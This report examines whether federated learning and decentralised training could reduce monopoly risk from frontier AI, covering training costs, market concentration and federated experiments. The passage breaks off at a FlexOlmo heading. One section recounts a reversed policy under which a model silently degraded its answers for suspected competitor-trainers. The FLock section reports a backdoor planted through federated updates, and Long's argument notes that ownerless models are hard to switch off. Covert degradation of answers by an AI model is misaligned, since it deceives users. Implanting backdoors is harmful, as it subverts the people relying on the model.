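# Can federated learning and decentralised training reduce monopoly risk from frontier AI? The evidence

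## The claim and what would have to be true

Federated learning and decentralised training are two ways of training a single AI model on computers in more than one place. In federated learning, the data stays with its holders, such as hospitals or national archives, and each holder sends model updates to a coordinator, which averages them. In decentralised training, the computers belong to many owners, who pool them over the internet. Researchers, start-ups and some policymakers propose both as a remedy for the fact that only a handful of companies train today's frontier models, meaning the most capable general models at a given date. Advocates usually also propose open weights (model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download and run) and open standards (shared technical rules that let one vendor's product work with another's, or replace it).

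The claim is that these measures would lower the risk of monopoly. People who make it have at least three different dangers in mind.

### What "monopoly" covers

In the antitrust sense, monopoly risk means market power, where one firm or a few can set the price of advanced AI and choose how fast it improves. This concern came up in September 2026, when several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, a laboratory backed by the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he argues that a freeze would give the market to whoever is ahead when it begins. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, told NPR that locked-out rivals can only sell themselves to the incumbent or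 close. Four consumers have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged deal to slow down, which they say will delay improvements to subscriptions they pay for. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash could also concentrate the market by letting dominant firms absorb their rivals, as in the age of the railroads.

Power over access is the ability to decide who may use a model and for what. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade its product's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system with them. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make, and he calls the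 result a "permissioned frontier". Low prices would not solve this problem, because five rival firms could undercut one another and still all refuse the same customer.

Political power is the broadest of these dangers and the hardest to measure. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, imagines schools where all the AI tutors run on a few base models, so that a few companies shape how a generation of pupils thinks about questions such as whether oligopolies are bad. He sees the same thing happening between states, with countries that cannot train a frontier model becoming customers who have little say in its design and are subject to rules that other governments wrote. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and chief science adviser to the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, similarly argues that no single company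 or country should determine who can build on AI, adapt it or benefit from it.

### Where control can sit

An AI service depends on several layers that somebody owns or runs, and a firm can hold power at any of them. Each proposal addresses only some of these layers.

| Layer | What its controller decides | Proposal that touches it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | who gets the hardware, and at what price | none directly |
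| Data centres | who can use computing power at scale | decentralised training |
| Data | what a model can learn from | federated learning |
| Training | design, goals, data mix, when to stop | federated learning and decentralised training, if participants get a say |
| Weights | who may copy, inspect or modify the model | open weights |
| Serving | who may use the running model, and on what terms | open weights, for those who can afford the machines |
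| Distribution | which model people meet in their apps and workplaces | open standards |

Open weights help most with access. A company can withdraw a hosted service or raise its price, as Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) points out, but it cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded. Open weights help less with computing power and control over development. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) observes that running a large open model for many users still takes specialised computers that most organisations cannot afford. On development, LeCun says in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), the plan for a federated frontier model: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." By the time the weights are released, the original developer has already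 chosen the data, the objectives and the architecture.

The Decentralization Research Center, which studies and favours alternatives to concentrated technology, published a map of these layers in October 2026, based on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. The Center found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training were still concentrated, but that working alternatives existed everywhere else. A working alternative may still have very few users.

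### How training works, and why it needs fast links

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights or parameters, and training adjusts them. The computers take a batch of text, which they handle as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from those before it. From the errors the computers calculate a gradient: for every weight, which way and how strongly a small change would alter the error. Then they move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. That is one update:

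new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Training repeats this many times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through roughly 235,000 updates as it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million.

No single chip could finish such a job in a useful time, so developers divide each batch. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every group of chips holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its share of the batch. The groups then exchange gradients and average them, so that all copies make the same update and stay identical. This exchange, called synchronisation, normally follows every batch, and each gradient exchanged contains one number for every weight in the model.

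In an example from Kryś and colleagues, chips that take four seconds to process a batch and one second to synchronise spend a fifth of their time waiting. Over the public internet, synchronisation might take 60 seconds, and the chips would then work only 6.25 per cent of the time. Assuming a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, Epoch AI calculates that one synchronisation of a model as large as DeepSeek v3 would take about eight days, and the full training run about 5,000 years. This is why developers put the chips in a single giant building with special cabling.

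Nodes (participating computers or groups of computers) can get round this by communicating less often. Each node trains alone for many batches, then sends a pseudo-gradient, the difference between its weights before and after that stretch. With 500 batches between exchanges, or about 33 minutes of local training, the chips in the example by Kryś and colleagues are busy more than 97 per cent of the time. But the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them can produce a worse model than constant synchronisation would have. Low-communication training covers methods that try to keep this loss small or that compress the messages. Federated learning similarly alternates local training with occasional averaging, mainly because its users want to keep the data where it is.

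Reinforcement learning, which developers now use after the first long stage of training (pre-training), suits slow connections much better than pre-training does. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a scoring rule picks out the good ones. Computers that only generate attempts can send back the text and its scores, while other computers calculate the gradients.

### Many sites, one owner

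A company with enough money can train across several sites without changing the algorithm, by buying fast links between them. Microsoft advertises a network between its AI data centres with up to 400 terabits of bandwidth, and OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a hypothetical run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The sites could synchronise after every batch in about a quarter of a second, and the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. The reason to spread the run out is that no single place can easily supply ten gigawatts of electricity.

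Epoch AI calls this "decentralized training", but one company would run every site, so "multi-site training" is a clearer name. Low-communication methods are useful for it too. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than twenty times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. Google owned the computers in all four regions and made every decision about the model. Kryś and colleagues expect multi-site training to help the leading companies get past their power shortages and so strengthen their lead.

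Decentralised training changes who owns the machines, but not necessarily who makes the decisions. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "decentralised" for runs without a central coordinating entity, and wrote in mid-2025 that no training protocol had fully achieved this. By their definition, a run still has a centre if one server merges all the updates, or if one organisation assigns the work and monitors the nodes, even without such a server. Standard federated learning has a central server by design. For Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance promises training with "no single authority over the run" but also lists "centralized technical integration" among its operating principles. The two are compatible if the partners really govern the centre, and the AI Alliance does plan a board of representatives from the major contributors. Someone will still have to decide the architecture and the merging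 rules before anyone's computer can join.

### The case for and the case against

Alexander Long makes the most ambitious case for decentralised training. He argues that only a few corporations and states can pay for a frontier model, and that a developer that spends hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on one will eventually stop giving the weights away. He thinks pooled training could last longer if it pays contributors. They would earn part-ownership in proportion to the computing they supplied, and nobody could use the model without credentials that the owners hold and can sell. His evidence that payment can attract enough hardware is Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some seventy times the draw of the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. If training attracted anything comparable, small firms and small countries could hold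 a share in a frontier model and have a say in its design. Long works for Pluralis, a start-up that builds such systems, and he accepts that a model with no single owner would be hard to switch off. His Bitcoin comparison has to be in watts because mining involves none of the arithmetic that training needs, so it is evidence about incentives but offers little evidence about the supply of usable machines. Developers have also continued to release open weights so far. The AI Alliance, which shares his dissatisfaction with open weights, describes open-weight models in 2026 as "everywhere".

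Epoch AI argues against the claim that decentralised training can reduce monopoly risk. It concludes that slow connections probably will not prevent training over the internet at frontier scale, though quality would suffer moderately. The obstacle is a shortage of computers. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used about a thousand times fewer arithmetic operations (FLOP) than the largest frontier models. These runs were growing faster, about twentyfold a year against fivefold, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade. The leading companies have little reason to join, since they can afford their own, more efficient data centres. They can also adopt whatever decentralised projects invent, as Kryś and colleagues note. On this view, decentralised training could succeed technically without changing which companies lead the industry, though Epoch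 AI thinks it could produce larger open models that trail the frontier.

### Four conditions

Long and Epoch AI differ mainly over how much hardware a network can attract, but hardware alone would not reduce monopoly risk. For decentralisation to do so, four conditions must hold, and each needs its own evidence: the model can be trained in a decentralised way, it is competitive, many parties control it in practice, and its existence changes market or political outcomes.

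Trainability is the easiest to test. Researchers can train the same model on the same data twice, once with constant synchronisation and once with very little, and compare the results. This isolates the effect of synchronising less, but the experiments often use reliable machines under one owner. Public runs over the internet involve strangers' computers, dropped connections and uneven hardware, but they usually lack a comparable, conventionally trained model to measure against.

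Whether a decentralised model is competitive depends on the date and on which model it is compared with. Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a project called Templar trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections with more than 70 contributors, and that the model came close to Meta's Llama 2 70B on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that a model of that size can be trained this way, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. We can benchmark a finished model against current ones, but we can only project whether future runs will keep up. How close a decentralised model needs to be to the best models depends on the danger in question. A substitute has to be nearly as good as the best models to restrain their price, while an older model may be enough to protect someone from losing access altogether. The Decentralization Research Center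 relies on similar reasoning when it concludes that the alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier.

Finding out who controls a network requires observing who actually writes the code, chooses the data, admits participants, holds the votes, can stop the run and owns the weights. Technical results don't show this, and a project's description of itself is weak evidence. A network controlled by one start-up might still add a competitor to the market and lower prices. But any new firm could do that, so the benefit would be due to decentralisation only if the start-up could not have trained its model without it.

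Training runs provide the least evidence about outcomes, which have to be judged by prices, market shares, how easily customers switch, and the legal powers that companies and governments hold. Decentralised models have little market history, so most of this evidence has to come from studies of the present market and from the record of open weights and open standards. Konwinski cites the internet as a precedent, since a few engineers kept its protocols open and whole industries grew on infrastructure that no company owned. This makes it plausible that openness at one layer can reshape a market. How much a model somewhat behind the frontier could reshape the AI market depends on what keeps the current leaders ahead.

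## Market studies: where concentration in frontier AI comes from

A frontier model costs a great deal to train and much less to run, which favours the developer with the most customers. Korinek and Vipra (2024) start their analysis of the AI market in *Concentrating Intelligence* from this cost structure. They distinguish the one-time cost of pre-training a model, the smaller cost of fine-tuning it for a particular use, and the cost of running it, which rises with every answer. The first two are fixed costs, the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, so more users mean a lower average cost, an effect known as economies of scale. One model can also edit text, write code and plan holidays, so a single training bill can support many products.

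The cost of computing for training frontier models has grown quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. They also cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes an April 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He said that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

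Developers also pay for trial runs and failed ideas, which most estimates of training cost leave out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes most of OpenAI's 2024 research computing to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Part of that money goes on serving customers, whereas ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy. In 2025 OpenAI's computing was split about evenly between research and running its products. At that split, doubling use would require about one and a half times as much computing, and the average computing cost per user would fall by about a quarter. AI therefore has economies of scale, but they are weaker than those of ordinary software such as a word processor.

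### A hypothetical training bill

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, stays current for a year, and costs $20 per user to run for that year. With N users, the average cost per user is:

$1 billion ÷ N + $20

A company with 100 million users has an average cost of $30 per user. A rival with an equally good model and 5 million users has an average cost of $220 per user. If the larger company charges $40, it makes a profit of $1 billion, while the rival would lose $180 per customer at that price.

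Suppose a thousand organisations pool their computers instead, and slow connections and uneven hardware make them use 30 per cent more computing for the same result. The total bill rises to $1.3 billion, or $1.3 million each.

| Hypothetical case | Training bill | Largest single payment | Cost per user with 5 million users | Cost per user with 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $1 billion | $1 billion | $220 | $30 |
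| A thousand contributors | $1.3 billion | $1.3 million | $280 | $33 |

Pooling means no single organisation has to raise a billion dollars, which could let in groups that could never have entered alone. It could also change who makes the decisions, if contributors get votes. But someone still has to cover the full fixed cost, which pooling increases. To recover their money, contributors need as many paying customers as a company would, and slightly more revenue from each.

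A government or a hospital group might not want its $1.3 million back. It could treat the money as the price of having a model it can trust, and publish the weights. Anyone could then offer the model for little more than its running cost of $20. This would put real pressure on the large company's price, but the pressure would come from giving the model away, which a single rich owner can also do. Korinek and Vipra write that competition had pushed the price of Meta's Llama models to zero, and that Meta could afford to release them because it earns its money from advertising.

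Decentralised training does not reduce the number of calculations, so it can save money only if contributors pay less for each one. An hour of computing may cost them less than it costs a data centre if their machines would otherwise stand idle. With a 30 per cent efficiency loss, their computing would have to be at least 23 per cent cheaper to bring the total bill below $1 billion. A network would also need to run its own experiments unless it could copy somebody else's findings. Korinek and Vipra report that copying has become harder because the leading laboratories have published their research much less freely since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

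### Chips and the companies that own them

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate from February 2024 that it controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most developers use. That market excludes the Tensor Processing Units that Google designs for itself. Epoch AI also counts chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and still finds that Nvidia's make up most of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, adds to its hold on customers because it works only with Nvidia chips. The company estimated that four million developers were using it in May 2023. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips.

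A few very large cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, buy much of the supply of AI chips. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It also finds that Google owns the most, because of its own AI chips, called TPUs. The estimate converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by its maximum speed at one kind of arithmetic, so it doesn't measure how well each chip does a particular job. The data also miss some owners.

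Owning chips and training frontier models are different businesses, although Google and Meta do both. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to the frontier developers. A pooled network could in principle use some of the rest, but the hyperscalers own much of it, and anyone else who wants to contribute modern hardware has to buy it from the same few chip designers.

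The market for AI chips can change quickly. In January 2025, FTC staff wrote that customers could only rent time on the AI chips of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, not buy them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. That gives Nvidia more competition, but from Google, which already owns more AI computing power than any other company.

### What competition authorities found

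Competition authorities have paid most attention to the links between the companies that own the computers and the companies that train the models. In April 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments. The large technology firms at its centre were major suppliers of computing power, data and talent to developers, and they also owned major apps and platforms through which customers would use the models. The CMA was concerned that these firms could protect their existing market power and extend it into AI.

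The CMA had begun its review in May 2023 and issued a first report that September (SCL, *CMA issues report on foundation models*, 2024). Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, later said that it had started out curious and now had "real concerns" (Cleary Gottlieb, *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models*, 2024). The CMA named three risks: firms that control important inputs could restrict access to them, firms that already dominate consumer or business markets could distort competition in AI, and partnerships could strengthen both kinds of power. It then opened inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and had closed all three inquiries by January 2025.

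The FTC had better access to the contracts because it used its legal powers in January 2024 to demand documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. Its staff studied what the companies supplied up to that September. Public sources report investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The documents showed what the investors got in return, although the terms varied between partnerships.

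The cloud companies received equity and a share of revenue. Some also gained consultation rights, early notice of important decisions, or exclusive or preferential treatment. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services, which the FTC's staff call "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's computers. The investor gets most of its cash back as cloud revenue and keeps the equity. The developer gets computing power at a discount, but switching providers would be expensive because of its contract and because it has adapted its software to the investor's systems. The investor may also learn about the developer's methods, finances and customers while building competing models.

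The FTC's staff presented these as things to watch. They did not define a market, carry out a formal economic analysis or assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they warned against applying their findings to other partnerships. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, agreed with the report only in part. The report is good evidence of how a few cloud companies gained influence over their nominal rivals, but it doesn't establish that they used this influence to raise prices or shut anyone out.

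### Data, talent and customers

Developers have already used much of the good text on the public internet, which makes private data more valuable. Google can train on YouTube, Meta on Facebook and Instagram, and xAI on posts from X. Outsiders find it increasingly hard to collect equivalent data. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey in which 79 per cent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Privacy law can make the imbalance worse, because rules against sharing data between companies hurt a newcomer more than a company that gathered the data itself.

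Korinek and Vipra suggest encouraging federated learning to reduce the incumbents' data advantage. Hospitals that trained a model together would not each need a data collection the size of Google's. However, Korinek and Vipra make this suggestion in a single sentence and do not estimate its effect. They also note that developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models, and so use computing power as a substitute for data. The better this works, the less federated learning would help newcomers that have data, such as hospital records, but lack chips.

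AI researchers are scarce too. They want to work where they can run large experiments, so companies with computing power find it easier to hire, and entrants have to pay a premium to hire staff away from them. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022. Large companies have also hired whole teams. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its employees, and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

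Finally, a company has to reach customers and keep them. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for about 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, including 30 percentage points that went to Microsoft, which sold the models in its own products. Google and Microsoft have since put AI into their email and office software, where people use it without choosing a supplier. The network effects that helped social media companies are weak here, because a person gains little directly when others use the same chatbot. Habit does more to keep customers, and flat monthly subscriptions discourage them from paying for a second service.

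Federated learning and decentralised training would relieve these sources of concentration very unevenly:

| Source of concentration | Federated learning | Decentralised training |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | No | Partly: it splits the bill but does not shrink it |
| Chips | No | Partly: it can use machines outside the large clouds, but contributors still buy from the same designers |
| Data | Partly: it can reach records that their holders will not release | No |
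| Talent | No | Slightly: outside researchers can work on larger runs |
| Distribution | No | No |
| Customer lock-in | No | Not for users, though it could make a developer less dependent on one cloud |

The last entry depends on contracts as well as technology. Low-communication training might let a developer split a run between Microsoft's and Amazon's data centres, but an exclusivity clause could still forbid it.

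### A contested oligopoly

Concentrated inputs have not produced a single dominant model. In November 2024 the four leading developers' models were so close that users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's about 55 per cent of the time, and to Anthropic's, which ranked fourth, about 58 per cent. Korinek and Vipra describe pricing as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more customer. OpenAI had reduced the cost of generating text by 92 per cent in less than twenty months. xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that the market is open to new firms if they have enough money.

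The lead has also kept changing. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that no later model had led for as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counted 17 changes of lead after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and reported that a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks.

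This count is by model, so it includes cases where a company overtook itself. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7 in December 2025, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 157.9 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.3 in April. The lead therefore probably passed between companies less often. Some leads are also too small to mean much. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and the margin of uncertainty around each score was more than ten points wide. It is fairer to say that two companies were level at the top, with others a few points behind.

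Computing power is similarly spread among the leading developers. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 are that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's company) 0.6 million. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. Still, no developer had an overwhelming share, and Anthropic remained competitive with considerably less computing power than OpenAI.

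This is an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, and they compete hard. That is better for prices than a monopoly. It offers less protection on access, because rival developers can still refuse the same customer, and the rivals are not fully independent. Even when Anthropic overtakes Google, Google still owns part of Anthropic and rents it computers. The hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power was also growing while the lead in capability changed every few weeks.

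### Why the studies cannot settle the future

A firm's market share alone does not show how much market power it has. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, draws on a long debate among economists about this. A firm can gain a large share by being more efficient, and a large share may not indicate power if the market is badly defined. Nvidia's 98 per cent share, for example, is lower if TPUs count as competitors. To show market power, an economist needs evidence about the particular market, such as whether customers could switch if the price rose.

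Low AI prices today are also ambiguous, because they could mean that the market is healthy or that several companies are accepting losses to outlast their rivals. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the early years of internet platforms, when many companies entered the market, each hoping to be the one that survived. The companies competed fiercely and lost money until only one or a few were left, which then earned monopoly profits.

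Which of these happens depends partly on whether costs or demand grow faster. Suppose customers pay developers $10 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. If each developer spends $1 billion a year on training, the market can support ten of them. If training costs then triple while that surplus only doubles, it can support six. Decentralised training would not change this arithmetic for groups that need to recover their costs. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits will rise faster.

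The market studies also identify a cause of concentration that internet platforms did not have. A laboratory with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner, and its lead could keep growing until nobody can catch up, as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly. Epoch AI's model scores up to July 2026 show no such runaway lead. However, they give little warning of one, because a laboratory could use its best model internally for months before outsiders could test it.

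Descriptions of this market can go out of date quickly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of other models and OpenAI had most of the market. Little more than a year later, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra rewrote the paper to describe fierce competition. The journal version, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), keeps that description and the warning that economies of scale may concentrate the market later.

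## Federated learning: experiments and deployments

Korinek and Vipra suggested federated learning as a way to reduce the large technology companies' advantage in data, but one of those companies, Google, invented it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues, who all worked there, wanted to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones without copying it to a data centre. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) presents their algorithm, federated averaging. DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication method for language models, descends from it.

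### Federated averaging

The algorithm repeats the same few steps:

1. A server sets the starting weights of the model.
2. It picks some of the participants (called clients) at random and sends them the current model.
3. Each client trains that model on its own data, in one or more passes.
4. The clients send back their new weights. The server averages them, counting each client in proportion to the number of examples it holds, and returns to step 2 with the result.

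With two clients, the average is:

new weights = (n₁ ÷ n) × w₁ + (n₂ ÷ n) × w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights that the clients send back, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of examples, and n is the total. Suppose the model has a single weight, which currently stands at 1.00. Client A has 300 examples, and its training moves the weight to 1.20. Client B has 100 examples and ends at 0.80. The server calculates:

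(300 ÷ 400) × 1.20 + (100 ÷ 400) × 0.80 = 1.10

Both clients start the next round from 1.10. A simple average would have left the model at 1.00, even though three quarters of the examples pointed to a higher weight.

McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 images, and then averaged them weight by weight. The average did better on the full set of images than either network alone if both had started from the same weights, but it performed badly if they had started from different random weights. This is why the server sends every client the same model at the start of a round. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer exchanges than a method that synchronised after every step.

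### Phones and institutions

McMahan and colleagues expected federated learning to run on a very large number of phones, each holding little data. A phone would upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and would take part only while charging and on wi-fi, a few times a day at most. Researchers call this cross-device federated learning. In cross-silo federated learning, a few institutions each bring servers, a steady connection and a large dataset. Only the cross-silo kind suits training large language models from scratch, because pre-training needs far more hardware than a phone has (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, *Photon*, 2024).

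Google's keyboard app, Gboard, was an early large deployment of federated learning on phones. Keyboards suit the method because the next word a user types shows what the model should have predicted, so nobody has to label the data. Google designed the model, ran the server and kept the trained model. Users got better suggestions and their messages stayed on their phones, but they had no more say over the model than before.

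Hospitals can negotiate in ways phone users can't. In 2021, Dayan and colleagues reported that 20 sites had trained a shared model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need, while each site kept its own records. Similar federations have since spread to other fields. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a federated platform for brain research at the Ontario Brain Institute and mature deployments in finance and manufacturing. It reports that federations most often fail because people and organisations don't coordinate. In regulated fields such as health, contracts and legal approvals delay projects more than computing does.

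### Why unlike data pulls the copies apart

Clients in federated learning hold different data, because hospitals treat different patients and people type different things. During local training, each copy of the model therefore moves towards whatever suits its own client's data, an effect researchers call client drift. If every client held a random sample of everybody's data, the copies would train towards roughly the same goal.

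An invented example shows why averaging doesn't always repair the damage. Two hospitals hold equal amounts of data, and the model again has one weight, w. Hospital A's error is w², which is lowest at 0. Hospital B's error is 4(w − 10)², which is lowest at 10 and rises four times as steeply. The best compromise is w = 8, where the combined error is 80. If each hospital trains until it reaches its own best value, the server averages 0 and 10 and gets 5, where the combined error is 125. Further rounds don't help, because the hospitals return to 0 and 10 each time. If they exchange results after every small step instead, the model settles at 8.

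Clients whose data differ have to communicate more often or accept a worse model. Researchers have developed other ways of merging updates that reduce this problem but don't remove it.

### Training language models from scratch

Sani and colleagues, from the University of Cambridge and the start-up Flower Labs, built Photon to pre-train language models by federated learning. They trained models of 1.3, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For the largest, they used eight Nvidia H100 chips at each of four sites, in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra, and ran the server in England. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The federated 7-billion-parameter model reached 13.8, against 16.6 for a conventionally trained one.

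This is an encouraging result, but Photon's advantage depends on slow connections. In Sani and colleagues' timings, Photon needed 95.5 hours of computing to bring the 7-billion-parameter model to the same perplexity that conventional training reached in 50.7 hours. They assumed a link of 10 gigabits per second, over which the conventional run would have spent another 97 hours communicating, so Photon still finished sooner. A company with fast cabling in one building would finish sooner with conventional training.

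The main runs also provide little evidence about training on private data. Sani and colleagues divided a public collection of web text among clients at random, so every client had similar material. In a separate test, they gave clients different kinds of text, such as academic papers, web pages and books. When every client took part in every round, training went much as it had with similar data, but it became less steady when only some took part.

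*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result under harder conditions. The researchers divided eight kinds of text among 800 clients, each with only 1,024 short passages, and trained a tiny model of 16 million parameters. Conventional training on the same data reached a perplexity of 89, while the 26 federated models ranged from 216 to 384. This experiment and Photon's differ in model size, number of clients and data per client, so comparing them doesn't show which of these matters most. A federation of a few large hospitals would, like Photon's, have a small number of well-equipped clients, but its data would be less uniform.

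Großer and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers judge such models. They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, and compared the scores. The federated models scored between 50.0 and 53.1, the conventional model scored 51.9, and five models with no pre-training scored between 50.9 and 52.6. The test could not detect whether a model had learned anything from pre-training, let alone whether federated training had made it worse. Larger models may behave differently, but a good score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that federated pre-training worked.

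### Adapting a model that somebody else built

Most research on federated language models concerns fine-tuning. *A Step Toward Federated Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the federated pre-training of models that handle both images and text "largely unexplored". Its method keeps an existing image model and language model frozen and trains only the part that connects them.

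Fine-tuning is easier because clients start from a working model and often train only a small set of added weights. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), which used Sherpa.ai's software, found that federated fine-tuning performed almost as well as training on pooled data and better than any institution training alone.

The US nuclear weapons laboratories have gone furthest in putting federated training into regular use. Kotevska and colleagues report that Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos continued pre-training Meta's Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on scientific papers published after Meta's training data ended. The laboratories have since trained models on proprietary data spread across all three, using machines that include El Capitan, the world's second-fastest supercomputer in June 2026. For these runs, Kotevska and colleagues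 report how quickly the computers processed text, but not how good the models were.

Quality results are available for another project, in which four US supercomputers with more than 1,700 GPUs fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on chemistry tasks. Each site had a different kind of task. Over eight rounds, the shared model's loss, a measure of its error on test questions, fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and it beat the model that each site had trained alone. The researchers had reserved all four machines for the same hours. In a smaller trial without reservations, each site's job waited in the ordinary queue, sometimes for longer than the training took.

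All these projects rely on a central server. In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to replace it with a blockchain and a group of validators who score each participant's submission. They fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 72B for eight simulated government agencies, each represented by a public dataset. The experiment ran on one cluster of 64 GPUs with fast internal links, so it tested FLock's method of merging participants' work but not training over the internet. On a general knowledge exam, the model scored 85.8 before fine-tuning and between 85.5 and 86.8 afterwards.

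Security improved more. When one participant tried to plant a hidden instruction in the model, the attack worked about 90 per cent of the time under ordinary federated averaging and almost never with FLock's validators. Cheng and colleagues label the paper as work in progress, and two of its four authors work for the company behind FLock.

FLock gives validators influence in proportion to the tokens they deposit, or stake. If one validator stakes 900 tokens and gives a submission 2 out of 10, while ten others stake 10 each and give it 9, the official score is 2.7. FLock also pays validators more when their scores are close to the official one, so the small validators have a reason to copy the large one. A rich validator could end up with much of the power that the server used to have.

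### FlexOlmo: contributions that stay separate

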